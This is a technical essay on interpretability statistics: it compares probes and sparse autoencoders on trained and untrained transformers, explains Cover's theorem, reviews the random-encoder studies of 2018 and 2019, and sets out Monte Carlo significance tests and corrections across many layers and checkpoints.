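Attention also adds some information about word order. Each position in a language model sees only itself and earlier positions, so the opening words of a text are included in more of the attention averages than the closing ones. In a four-token text, taking the mean of these averages across positions gives the tokens weights of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The residual stream also contains the evenly weighted average, and a linear probe can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" by comparing the two. The MLP blocks add random non-linear functions of these inputs, some of which respond to combinations of words. A probe on an untrained transformer can therefore do slightly better than a pure bag-of-words classifier.

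How much of the original signal survives depends on the architecture and the scale of the initial weights. Suppose a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, and each adds an unrelated vector $r$ times as long as the token vector $h_0$. Then $h_0$ makes up $1/(1 + 64r^2)$ of the final squared length, which is 61% for $r = 0.1$ and 1.5% for $r = 1$. Large weights also push attention scores away from zero, so each head attends to a few arbitrary tokens instead of averaging. The information may still be present, but it will be harder to recover with a linear probe.

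*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false positives in interpretability research, measures this loss in Pythia-160M. The experiment keeps the trained token vectors, randomizes the weights of the transformer blocks 100 times, and fits linear probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The probe explains about 45% of the variance in the coordinates before any block and about 38% after all the random blocks. Trained blocks do better than random ones, clearly so in the final layers. Training had already shaped the token vectors, so the 45% is not a step-0 score. With random token vectors, a probe could use only the fragments that place names share, such as "San" or "ville".

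### More dimensions than examples

The number of dimensions has a second effect, which is easy to confuse with the first. Given enough adjustable numbers, a linear probe can separate its training examples under any labelling at all. Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens in 1965. Take $p$ points in general position (no coincidental alignments) and a linear classifier with $N$ adjustable numbers, counting the constant. The points can have $2^p$ different labellings with two classes, and the classifier can separate

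$$C(p, N) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{k}$$

of them. With four points in a plane, $N$ is 3, and the formula gives 14 of the 16. The missing two are those that put opposite corners of the quadrilateral in the same class. Four short prompts make this concrete:

- "spread the disease" (harmful)
- "stop the cure" (harmful)
- "stop the disease" (harmless)
- "spread the cure" (harmless)

Together, the two harmful prompts contain the same words, equally often, as the two harmless prompts. A bag-of-words classifier therefore gives both pairs the same total score, whatever its weights, so it can't put both harmful prompts above a threshold and both harmless ones below it.

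If $p$ is no greater than $N$, every labelling is separable. For large $p$, the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give an approximation for the separable fraction:

$$\frac{C(p,N)}{2^p} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \mathrm{erf}\left(N\sqrt{\frac{2}{p}} - \sqrt{\frac{p}{2}}\right)\right]$$

The fraction drops sharply around $p = 2N$, where it equals one half. For a probe on Olmo 3 7B, with 4,096 weights and a constant, about 98% of labellings are separable with 8,000 training prompts, half with 8,194, and about 1% with 8,400. Most probing studies of harmfulness use far fewer prompts than this, so a probe is certain or almost certain to reach perfect training accuracy, whatever the labels mean.

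A probe that fits its training prompts won't necessarily do well on new ones. With 2,000 prompts labelled by coin toss, the probe will classify every training prompt correctly but score at chance on held-out prompts. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71.2% of its random tags right on new sentences only because most of the words in those sentences had appeared in training. Cover's theorem therefore can't explain an AUROC of 0.9 on held-out prompts at step 0, but the word-frequency signal can. Extra dimensions help the probe use that signal by giving it more freedom in setting the words' weights.

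### The random-encoder experiments of 2018 and 2019

Machine learning researchers had used random networks as feature extractors for decades before anyone probed language models. Language researchers began to take them seriously as baselines in 2018, while testing sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. Many of these encoders were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word and update an internal state.

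Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. They compared three encoder architectures, trained each of them on several objectives, such as translation, and included untrained versions with random weights. All the encoders, trained or not, received word vectors from fastText, an existing set that its developers had trained on large amounts of text. The best untrained encoder was an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the maximum of each internal number over all positions. These are its accuracies in percent, along with those of two simpler baselines:

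| Task | TF-IDF word counts | Averaged fastText vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Top-level phrase structure | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |

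Training the LSTM raised its score on tense by 0.3 points but lowered its score on word content by 30, which would make sense if translation requires the network to merge words with similar meanings. Scores also depended heavily on architecture. On word content, an untrained convolutional encoder, which combines neighbouring words in fixed windows, scored 17.1%, and an LSTM that keeps just its last state scored 43.8%. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the best architecture "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations".

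Much of the accuracy seems to come from the word vectors instead. The tense task's training and test sets share no main verbs, yet averaging the fastText vectors gives 89.1% accuracy, as much as the untrained LSTM. The vectors beat word counts by 11 points because similar forms of different verbs already lie close together in them. The embeddings in a step-0 checkpoint are untrained, so they lack this structure.

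Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used random word vectors as well, which makes their baseline much closer to a step-0 checkpoint. They probed LSTMs for each word's part of speech and for its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They fitted the probes, which were small neural networks, on all of the labelled sentences (the full dataset has about 50,000), then on 10% and on 1%. They also reported results for always choosing a word's most frequent tag in the training data. The random network's figures below are for its first layer, and the trained network is a bidirectional language model.

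| Task and share of labelled data | Most frequent tag for the word | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When probes are trained on all the data, the trained network beats the random one by 3.2 points on part-of-speech tagging. With 1% of the data, the gap grows to 20.3 points, and the random network does worse than a lookup table of words and tags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to identify a word a few positions away from the one whose activation the probe was reading. The random networks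 beat every trained network at this, so the trained networks' higher tagging scores can't come from better access to the identity of neighbouring words.

The results for the layer below the LSTM match the derivation almost exactly. A probe on random word vectors scored 90.2% on parts of speech, compared with 89.9% for the most-frequent-tag rule, because it was using the vectors as keys in a lookup table. Trained word vectors scored only slightly higher, at 90.6%. With 1% of the data, however, the random vectors fell to 79.1% and the trained ones only to 89.7%, presumably because a probe can apply what it learns about one word to others with similar trained vectors.

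A year later, Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested random encoders on practical tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. They built three designs on top of pretrained word vectors. The first multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results. The second was a random LSTM, and the third was an echo state network, a type of random recurrent network whose settings make the influence of old inputs fade. They compared these with two trained encoders, InferSent, which needs a large set of labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought, which took about a month to train. Averaged over ten tasks, InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points, while SkipThought scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder. Wieting and Kiela note that the comparison with SkipThought is not entirely fair, because SkipThought used older word vectors.

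They also ran the ten probing tasks from Conneau and colleagues. The random encoders did best relative to the trained ones on tasks where a few words reveal the answer, and fell behind on tasks that depend on word order. On word content, the random matrix reached 97.1%, above InferSent (93.5%) and SkipThought (79.9%). On detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, it scored 49.8%, which is chance, because pooling discards word order. The random LSTM got 55.2% on that task and the echo state network 62.9%, compared with 57.3% for InferSent and 69.4% for SkipThought. Random recurrent layers evidently preserve some word order, and random attention should too.

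One high score for an untrained network, reported in 2018, probably reflects some detail of the set-up. In the odd-man-out task, the probe has to tell whether someone has replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one ("a spoonful" for "a ploy"). Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM scored 73.3%, which they took as a sign of unexplained biases in the architecture, because neither averaged vectors nor word position should help. But six of the seven trained versions also scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, which is suspiciously uniform. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7% on the same task, and neither of their trained encoders exceeded 54.5%. They warn that the handling of padding (filler that brings sentences to equal length) can favour some methods over others.

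Wieting and Kiela found that scores mostly rose as they increased the dimension from 512 to 24,576, and cited Cover's theorem to explain this. But multiplying 300-dimensional word vectors by a random matrix and averaging the result is a linear operation, which can't make inseparable classes separable, however many dimensions it produces. The improvement must come from the non-linear steps, such as taking maxima, or from how the classifier was fitted.

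### What a high untrained score means

Wieting and Kiela quote Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who popularised random features in machine learning and interpret such a success in two ways. On a good day, they conclude that random features are powerful. On a bad day, they conclude, "that problem was trivial. Even random features cracked it." Researchers are similarly divided over what a high score on an untrained language model implies about probing.

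Some readers conclude that the probe is worthless, because a probe that finds harmfulness in random numbers would find it anywhere. Hewitt and Liang give this worry a theoretical basis by arguing that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that this can be a serious problem in practice. In one experiment, linear probes for sentiment were fitted on 1,000 sentences from film reviews to each layer of BERT, a 2018 transformer, and of 100 copies of it with random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat chance by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies, although the later layers were starting to do better. A comparison with chance alone would have suggested that every layer of BERT represents sentiment.

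A high score on an untrained network means that a probe's accuracy on that dataset isn't evidence of what the network has learned, but it doesn't make the probe worthless. These probes classify held-out texts correctly because some words really are more common in one class than in the other. The same kind of probe can also tell trained from untrained networks under better conditions, as Zhang and Bowman's did once they reduced the amount of labelled data.

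The other common conclusion, that the information was present all along and the network didn't learn it, is correct for the untrained network. Belinkov explains that fitting a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. By this measure, a random network that gives every text a different activation already carries all the information in the text, so training can only discard information, as it did with word content. To determine when a representation forms, one therefore has to measure how easily a probe can extract the property, for example by testing whether a linear probe can do so or whether a few labels are enough.

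It is a mistake to conclude that a trained network didn't learn something because it scores no higher than a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions against this when reporting a similar experiment on parts of speech, in which only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but a probe could already read much of it from the token vectors. The paper proposes measuring how much higher the trained model scores than the random one. If the difference is zero, we can't tell from that dataset whether training built anything.

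"Present" also overstates what the untrained network has. The texts contain the word "bomb", the labels supply the fact that bombs are dangerous, and the random network contributes only a distinct vector for the word. A trained network may contribute part of the knowledge itself, which one can test by keeping some harmful words, such as "poison", out of the probe's training prompts. On an untrained model, "poison" gets whatever weight its random vector happens to produce, as in the toy example, so the probe should do no better than chance on prompts where only held-out words signal harm. If it does better than chance on the trained model, the trained vectors must already place "poison" near the harmful words that the probe has seen.

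A model that had learned only which words are alike would still do well on such a test. Prompts like "stop the cure" and "stop the disease" are harder, because judging them by whether the last word is pleasant or unpleasant gives the wrong answer. With enough prompts of this kind, a linear probe on the token vectors stays at chance whether those vectors are random or trained, and any success in later layers must come from how the layers combine words. Random layers can also combine words slightly, so this comparison needs an untrained model too.

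## Building untrained baselines and testing against them

Researchers can build an untrained model by loading the checkpoint that the developers saved before training, drawing new random weights, or randomising only part of the trained model. These networks can produce different baseline scores, and a lead over one doesn't mean the same thing as a lead over another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report which baseline they used.

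### What each baseline keeps

| Baseline | What it shares with the trained model | What a lead over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint | Architecture and the run's own starting weights | This training run made the property easier to read |
| Fresh random draws | Architecture and initialisation recipe | The score is outside the range that random starting weights produce |
| Random weights matched to the trained ones | Architecture, plus the mean and variance of every weight matrix | The pattern of the weights matters, and not only their size |
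| Trained token vectors with random blocks | Architecture and everything the token vectors learned | The blocks learned something that a probe can use |
| One random block | All the other weights | That block's learned weights matter |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | The method depends on individual coordinates |
| Shuffled labels | The whole model and all its activations | The labels are related to the texts |

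A plot of scores against training steps naturally starts at the step-0 checkpoint, because all later checkpoints were trained from its weights. A fresh draw of the weights uses the same initialisation recipe with a different random seed. A software library's default initialisation may differ from the one the developers used, so reproducing the recipe takes some care. If a step-0 checkpoint exists, the researcher can check that each matrix in the fresh network has the same standard deviation as the corresponding matrix in that checkpoint.

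Training also changes the size of the weights, and size alone affects how much a random network preserves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by replacing each weight matrix of a trained Pythia model with normally distributed noise of the same mean and variance. On several measures of SAE quality, these matched networks resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 checkpoint did, which Heap and colleagues suspect is due to the size of the weights.

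To help date when a representation forms, a researcher can compare each checkpoint with a random network whose weights have the same variance. Suppose a harmfulness probe scores 0.80 at step 0 and 0.86 at step 2,000. If a random network matched to step 2,000 also scores 0.86, the growth of the weights is enough to explain the rise. The match is only partial, because trained matrices often stretch a few directions much more than the rest, and random weights with the same variance don't reproduce that.

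Heap and colleagues also built a baseline that keeps the trained token vectors and the output matrix, which turns final activations into predictions, and randomises the rest of the network. The output matrix doesn't affect a probe on the residual stream. This baseline already has whatever the token vectors learned, such as the similarity between "bomb" and "poison", so any advantage the trained model has over it must come from the blocks. In a study of training checkpoints, the token vectors should come from the same checkpoint as the model under test, because vectors from the finished model would make the baseline too strong for early checkpoints.

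Re-initialising a single block tests whether that block's learned weights matter to the score. A small drop is hard to interpret because earlier blocks may already have written the property into the residual stream. The *Dead Salmons* paper also describes networks in which other pathways compensate when researchers disable a component. A large drop is also ambiguous if the probe is several blocks later, because the blocks in between receive inputs unlike any from training.

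Another control from Heap and colleagues keeps all the trained weights but gives every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so "bomb" has a different vector each time it appears. A probe on this network can't recognise words, so it should score at chance. If it does better, the two classes probably differ in some property that doesn't depend on the words, such as length.

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between texts and classes but leaves the network unchanged. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used this control on small sequence models trained on artificial tasks. In one task, where the model tracks whether the number of ones in a string so far is odd or even, probes fitted to shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% at every layer, whereas probes fitted to the real labels reached 100%. This shows that the fitting and scoring procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself.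 But beating shuffled labels is no evidence of training, because on most harmfulness datasets the words in the prompts are related to the labels, and probes on an untrained model would beat them too.

The *Dead Salmons* paper also lists partly trained checkpoints as baselines. These checkpoints have already learned something, so they set a stricter standard than any random network.

### Rotated activations

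A random rotation multiplies every activation at a layer by the same random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which changes all the coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. If a probe with weights $w$ gives the activation $h$ a score of $w \cdot h + b$, the probe with weights $Qw$ gives the rotated activation exactly the same score:

$$(Qw) \cdot (Qh) + b = w \cdot h + b$$

The direction (2, 1) gives the activation (3, 1) a score of 7. A quarter turn sends each point $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, so the direction becomes (−1, 2), the activation becomes (−1, 3), and the score is still 1 + 6 = 7. Every probe on the original activations has a rotated counterpart that gives the same scores on the rotated activations. The best achievable separation is therefore the same, and an unregularised probe that finds it will score the same on held-out prompts. Difference-of-means directions rotate with the data. Penalising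 the squared length of $w$ makes no difference either, because the rotated direction $Qw$ is as long as $w$.

Rotating the activations cannot show that training helped a linear probe, because the probe scores exactly as well on the rotated activations as on the originals. A rotation can test claims about individual coordinates, such as the claim that one entry of the activation tracks harmfulness, because it spreads that entry over all the others. It can also show whether a supposedly neutral procedure depends on the coordinates. For example, Adam, a popular optimiser, sets a separate step size for each weight, so a probe trained with Adam can score differently after a rotation if training stops before the probe converges.

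Rotations can also test claims about a fixed direction. For example, a researcher might apply the finished model's harmfulness direction unchanged to an early checkpoint. Rotating the direction at random, while leaving the activations alone, shows how well an arbitrary direction would have done. Jiang makes a similar comparison for interventions, measuring how much a model's accuracy drops when a probe's direction is removed from the activations and how much it drops when each of 500 random directions is removed instead.

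### Step 0 is one draw

With a different random seed, every token would have had a different vector, the random layers would have mixed the vectors differently, and the probe's step-0 score would have changed a little. The step-0 score is therefore one draw from a distribution, which isn't enough to estimate the distribution's spread. If a trained checkpoint scores 0.93 and step 0 scores 0.91, the gap could be due to training or to variation between seeds.

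The *Dead Salmons* paper proposes a Monte Carlo test for this. The researcher builds $B$ random networks, runs the whole probing procedure on each one, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null scores} \ge \text{observed score}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the null scores come from the random networks and the observed score from the trained one. To see why this works, suppose that the trained network were just another random draw. Its score would then be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B + 1$ scores. The chance of coming top would be $1/(B+1)$, the chance of being in the top two would be $2/(B+1)$, and so on. The formula gives the observed score's place in that ranking, divided by $B + 1$.

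| Null scores at or above the observed score | $p$ for $B = 20$ | $p$ for $B = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |
| 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 | 2/101 = 0.020 |
| 4 | 5/21 = 0.238 | 5/101 = 0.0495 |
| 5 | 6/21 = 0.286 | 6/101 = 0.059 |

With the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the trained network has to beat every one of 20 random networks, or at least 96 of 100. Both tests have a false positive rate of at most 5%, but using 100 random networks makes real differences easier to detect. If the random networks' scores are normally distributed and the trained network scores two standard deviations above their mean, the result will be significant about 63% of the time with 20 random networks and 92% with 100.

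A comparison with the step-0 checkpoint alone is this test with $B = 1$, for which the smallest possible $p$ is 0.5. Even with ten step-0 checkpoints from ten training runs, $p$ couldn't fall below 1/11, or 0.091, so a researcher who wants a significance test needs to initialize new random networks. This is practical because running the prompts through a random network takes as much computation as running them through one checkpoint. Adding 20 random networks to a study that already probes 37 checkpoints would increase its computation by about half.

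A rotation, for example, is an uninformative baseline. Every null score ties with the observed one, so $p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1$ no matter how much the model has learned.

A small $p$ shows that training changed the score, but not by how much. With enough test prompts, a lead of half a point can be significant, so the gap needs reporting too. All the scores also come from the same prompts, and the $p$-value doesn't measure how much they would vary with a different set. Resampling the prompts (bootstrapping) estimates that variation and can reuse stored activations.

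### Correcting for many layers and checkpoints

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The paper produces a similar result using a BERT with entirely random weights. It correlates the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with individual components of the activations at each layer, and some of the correlations fall below $p = 0.05$. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations, but it won't remove the above-chance performance of a probe on the same network, because the words really do carry the sentiment.

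A random network will still pass the test up to 5% of the time, so the paper's claim that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain once the test uses fully random networks is a little too strong. False positives become more likely when a study probes many layers and checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson fits probes to 16 layers of OLMo 2 1B at 37 checkpoints, which makes 592 combinations. If a researcher tested each one separately at the 5% level, about 30 would be significant even if training had no effect.

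The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each $p$-value by the number of tests. It works badly with Monte Carlo tests, because with $B$ random draws $p$ can't go below $1/(B+1)$. With 100 random networks and only 16 tests, the smallest corrected value is 16 × 0.0099 = 0.16, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. With 592 tests, the researcher would need at least 11,839 random networks. Jiang avoids the problem by using many draws and only eight primary tests. Some tests use 500 random directions, so their smallest possible $p$ is about 0.002. The others use 200 random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction, so their smallest possible $p$ is about 0.005. Under the Holm procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni, all eight corrected values are 0.02 or less.

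A maximum statistic needs far fewer draws. For a set of layers at one checkpoint, it works as follows:

1. At each layer, compute the mean and standard deviation of all $B + 1$ scores, and convert every score to $z$, its distance from the mean in standard deviations.
2. For each random network $b$, record its highest value at any layer, $M_b$.
3. Compare each of the trained network's layers with those maxima:

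$$p_\ell = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge z_\ell\}}{B + 1}$$

A layer of the trained model now has to score higher than the best layer of nearly every random network. If the trained network were another random draw, its best layer would do that at most 5% of the time, so the chance of any false positive across all the layers is at most 5%. The scores have to be converted to $z$ because random networks score higher at some layers than at others, and the maximum would otherwise keep coming from the same few layers.

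In an invented example with 16 layers and 100 random networks, the trained model's layer 9 has $z = 2.4$. One random network reaches 2.4 at that layer, which gives an uncorrected $p$ of 2/101, or 0.020. But eight of the 100 reach 2.4 in at least one layer, so the maximum statistic gives a corrected $p$ of 9/101, or 0.089. Bonferroni would give 16 × 0.020 = 0.32. The maximum statistic corrects less heavily because it accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers' scores. It also corrects for the common practice of reporting only the best layer, since it uses each random network's best layer too.

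Extending this to checkpoints requires null runs, each with one null network per checkpoint, instead of single null networks. One way to make a null run is to fix a set of random numbers for each seed and rescale it to match the mean and variance of the weights at each checkpoint. $M_b$ then becomes the highest $z$ at any layer and any checkpoint. This takes a lot of compute, because 20 seeds and 37 checkpoints make 740 networks.

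If the aim is to find an onset, the researcher can use a method that takes less compute: test the checkpoints from last to first, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first that fails. The onset is the earliest checkpoint in the unbroken run of passes. Because testing ends at the first failure, the chance of any false positive stays at 5% without a correction for the number of checkpoints, and the same set of fresh draws can be used for all of them. The researcher has to decide the order in advance, and one weak checkpoint late in training ends the search.

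### Three tests on BERT and Pythia

The *Dead Salmons* paper applies its test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. It scores all the probes by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and, for each part, fits a probe to the other nine and tests it on that part.

| | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Place coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | BERT | Pythia-160M |
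| Data | 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews | 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a news dataset | Names of places around the world |
| Activation | Average over the sentence | One per token | Average over the name |
| Random networks | All weights random | All weights random | Random blocks with trained token vectors |
| Compared with guessing | Every layer better | Best in the middle layers | Token vectors already far better |
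| Compared with random networks | No layer significantly better | Only middle layers significantly better | Final layers clearly better |

The non-significant result for sentiment seems more likely to be due to low statistical power, though it could mean that BERT's training made sentiment no easier for a linear probe to read. Testing each layer separately ignores the later layers' upward trend relative to the random networks. The test set is also small. An accuracy of around 70% on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test could easily miss an advantage of a point or two. The part-of-speech experiment uses only 500 sentences, but each has a dozen or more labelled words, for several thousand in total, which may be partly why it finds differences.

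More random networks wouldn't help much, because 100 are enough to detect most leads of two standard deviations. More test sentences would help, and IMDb's 50,000 labelled reviews could supply them. The training set is better kept the same size, since Zhang and Bowman found that a trained network's lead over a random one shrinks as the probe gets more labels. Another option is to choose several layers in advance, such as the last four, and test their average score once.

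To show that two networks are equal, a researcher needs a confidence interval for the gap between them, because a significance test can't show this, however high its power. An interval from −1 to +1 point would support the conclusion that training made no difference, while one from −1 to +8 would leave the question open.

Some layers in the part-of-speech experiment may be significant only because several layers were tested. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would raise the smallest possible $p$ to 0.12, so the paper evidently assessed each layer's significance separately. Applying the maximum statistic to the same 100 random networks would show which of the middle layers remain significant, with no extra computation.

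In the place experiment, a ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) reaches an $R^2$, or share of variance explained, of about 0.45 on the trained token vectors and 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained model's final layers outperform the random blocks with an effect size of about 25. The paper concludes from this that the model learns to encode spatial information beyond what its token vectors already contain.

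That conclusion requires a comparison with 0.45 as well as 0.38. A final layer with an $R^2$ of 0.44 would score well above the random blocks but still contain slightly less readable information about location than the token vectors. The trained blocks would then have preserved the information better than random blocks do, without adding to it. The choice of baseline also affects the estimate of when the representation forms, since a checkpoint may pass one baseline long before the other.

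The effect size of 25 is also less impressive than it sounds. If it is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the random networks' scores, the standard deviation is at most 0.025, because $R^2$ can't exceed 1. It is probably much smaller. If the gap were 0.1, for example, it would be 0.004. A large effect size can therefore result from random networks that all score nearly the same, even if the trained blocks improve the prediction only modestly.

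### Tuning the baseline's probe

All these comparisons assume that the probe does as well as it can on each network. Probe settings that suit a trained model can be wrong for an untrained one, mainly because the two models' activations differ in size, so using identical settings for both can make the comparison unfair.

If the activations at step 0 are 50 times smaller than the trained model's, a probe trained with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of steps may stop long before it has fitted the training prompts. Each step of ordinary gradient descent changes the probe's weights in proportion to $h$, so it changes the score $w \cdot h$ in proportion to $\lVert h \rVert^2$. Each step therefore moves the untrained model's scores 2,500 times less. Adam keeps the size of its steps roughly constant, which reduces the factor to 50. The constant $b$ doesn't shrink with the activations, so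 it can also put the threshold in the wrong place, which lowers accuracy but not AUROC. The measured floor is then too low, and the trained model's lead looks larger than it is.

Penalties on large weights cause a similar problem. If activations are 50 times smaller, the weights have to be 50 times larger to produce the same scores, which makes a penalty on their squares 2,500 times larger. In Jiang's hardest case, with 64,000 training examples and 11 classes, too strong a penalty reduced one layer's accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418 on the same activations. Jiang also records whether each fit converges, and marks the result as failed if the fit for any layer doesn't.

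The usual remedy for differences in size is to standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both should be computed from the training split alone, as in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which standardises because the penalty would otherwise affect coordinates with high and low variance differently. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, standardise each layer separately. Standardising makes the probe easier to optimise, but they point out that it can't change whether two classes are linearly separable, because the probe's weights and constant can compensate for the shift and rescaling.

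Theodoridis and colleagues also try learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 for each layer, choose the one that does best on a separate validation set, and report its accuracy on the test set. They repeat this ten times and average the results. They use this procedure to compare layers of trained models, but it would also work for comparing a trained model with an untrained one. Both models should get the same search, though it may well select different learning rates for each. In a Monte Carlo test, every random network needs its own search too. With 100 networks, 16 layers and ten learning rates, that makes 16,000 fits, which is manageable because linear probes train quickly.

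Reblitz-Richardson trains probes the same way at every checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and 50 passes over the training data, on unstandardised activations. At step 0, the probes for morally loaded words average 58.6% accuracy across the 16 layers, while a TF-IDF classifier gets 86% on the same dataset. A probe on random token vectors can in principle come close to a word-count classifier, so the 27-point gap needs an explanation.

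Undertraining is possible, but another result from the same study suggests that tiny activations are an unlikely cause, at least in the early layers. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and so on, and recorded the lowest level at which accuracy fell below 60%. At step 0, this level averaged 1.4 for the early layers, so some of those probes must have kept at least 60% accuracy under noise with a standard deviation of 1. That much noise would have swamped activations with entries of a few hundredths. The middle and late layers averaged 0.1, the lowest level tested, which is also the value recorded when a probe's accuracy is below 60% without noise. The early layers therefore probably score above the 58.6% average and the later ones below it, which would be expected if the random layers obscure the token vectors. The small dataset of 240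 sentence pairs may also be a factor.

Refitting the step-0 probes with standardised activations and a range of learning rates would show how much of the gap comes from how the probes were trained. This could change the onset date, because Reblitz-Richardson defines onset as the first checkpoint where average accuracy reaches 70%. If better-tuned probes reached 70% at step 0, onset would move from the reported step 1,000 to step 0, before any training.

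A difference-of-means direction is a quick check on a fitted probe because it has no learning rate, number of steps or penalty to tune. If its AUROC at step 0 is well above the fitted probe's, the fitted probe is underperforming. Maruyama and Pace use such directions on Olmo 3 7B, so their step-0 score of about 0.9 doesn't depend on optimiser settings.

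## Sparse features in untrained and partly trained transformers

A probe can succeed on an untrained network because its labels supply the information about which words go with harm. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also finds features in untrained networks, even though it gets no labels, and the usual automatic procedure gives many of them sensible descriptions. A researcher who fits SAEs to successive checkpoints and looks for the first feature labelled "weapons" could therefore find one at step 0.

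### How researchers label and score features

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many to read through by hand, so researchers have language models describe them. An explainer model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. A judge model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new passages. If the predictions are accurate, researchers count the feature as interpretable.

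The judge's task has two common versions. In detection, the judge sees plain passages and picks out those containing a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. For a feature that is active on the word "bomb", the judge in detection should accept "The bomb squad arrived at noon" and reject "The train arrived at noon". In fuzzing, it should accept the first sentence if "bomb" is marked and reject it if "noon" is marked. A description that gets only the general topic right can do well at detection, but fuzzing requires it to identify the words.

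The scores also depend on the mix of passages. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, uses a form of detection with 14 passages per feature, ten of them random. A judge that rejected every passage would typically get about 10 out of 14 right, or 71%. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the same judge would get 50%. An accuracy of 75% can therefore be only slightly better than rejecting every passage in one study, but much better in another.

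Neither version of the task measures whether the feature represents anything complicated. If a feature is active only on the word "papers", then "the word 'papers'" describes it perfectly.

### SAEs on random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores distinguish trained transformers from random ones. They fitted SAEs to the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model, the step-0 checkpoint, two re-randomised models (one keeping the trained token vectors) and the noise control, in which a token has a new random vector every time it appears. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and set all but the 32 strongest to zero for each token. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer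 and judge.

On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing AUROCs of the trained and random models overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. The random models did relatively badly at the smallest size, but the gap narrowed at larger sizes. On measures of SAE reconstruction quality, the random models were also much closer to the trained model than to the control.

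The results don't seem to depend on the settings. They held when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size on Pythia-160M, and when they used ten times as much SAE training data on two of the models. On Pythia-1B, they also tried an SAE with only twice as many entries as dimensions and four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations much less well, but its features got similar explanation scores. However, a sample of 100 features is small when the dictionary for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 entries. It can show what a typical feature is like but would probably miss a few hundred unusual ones.

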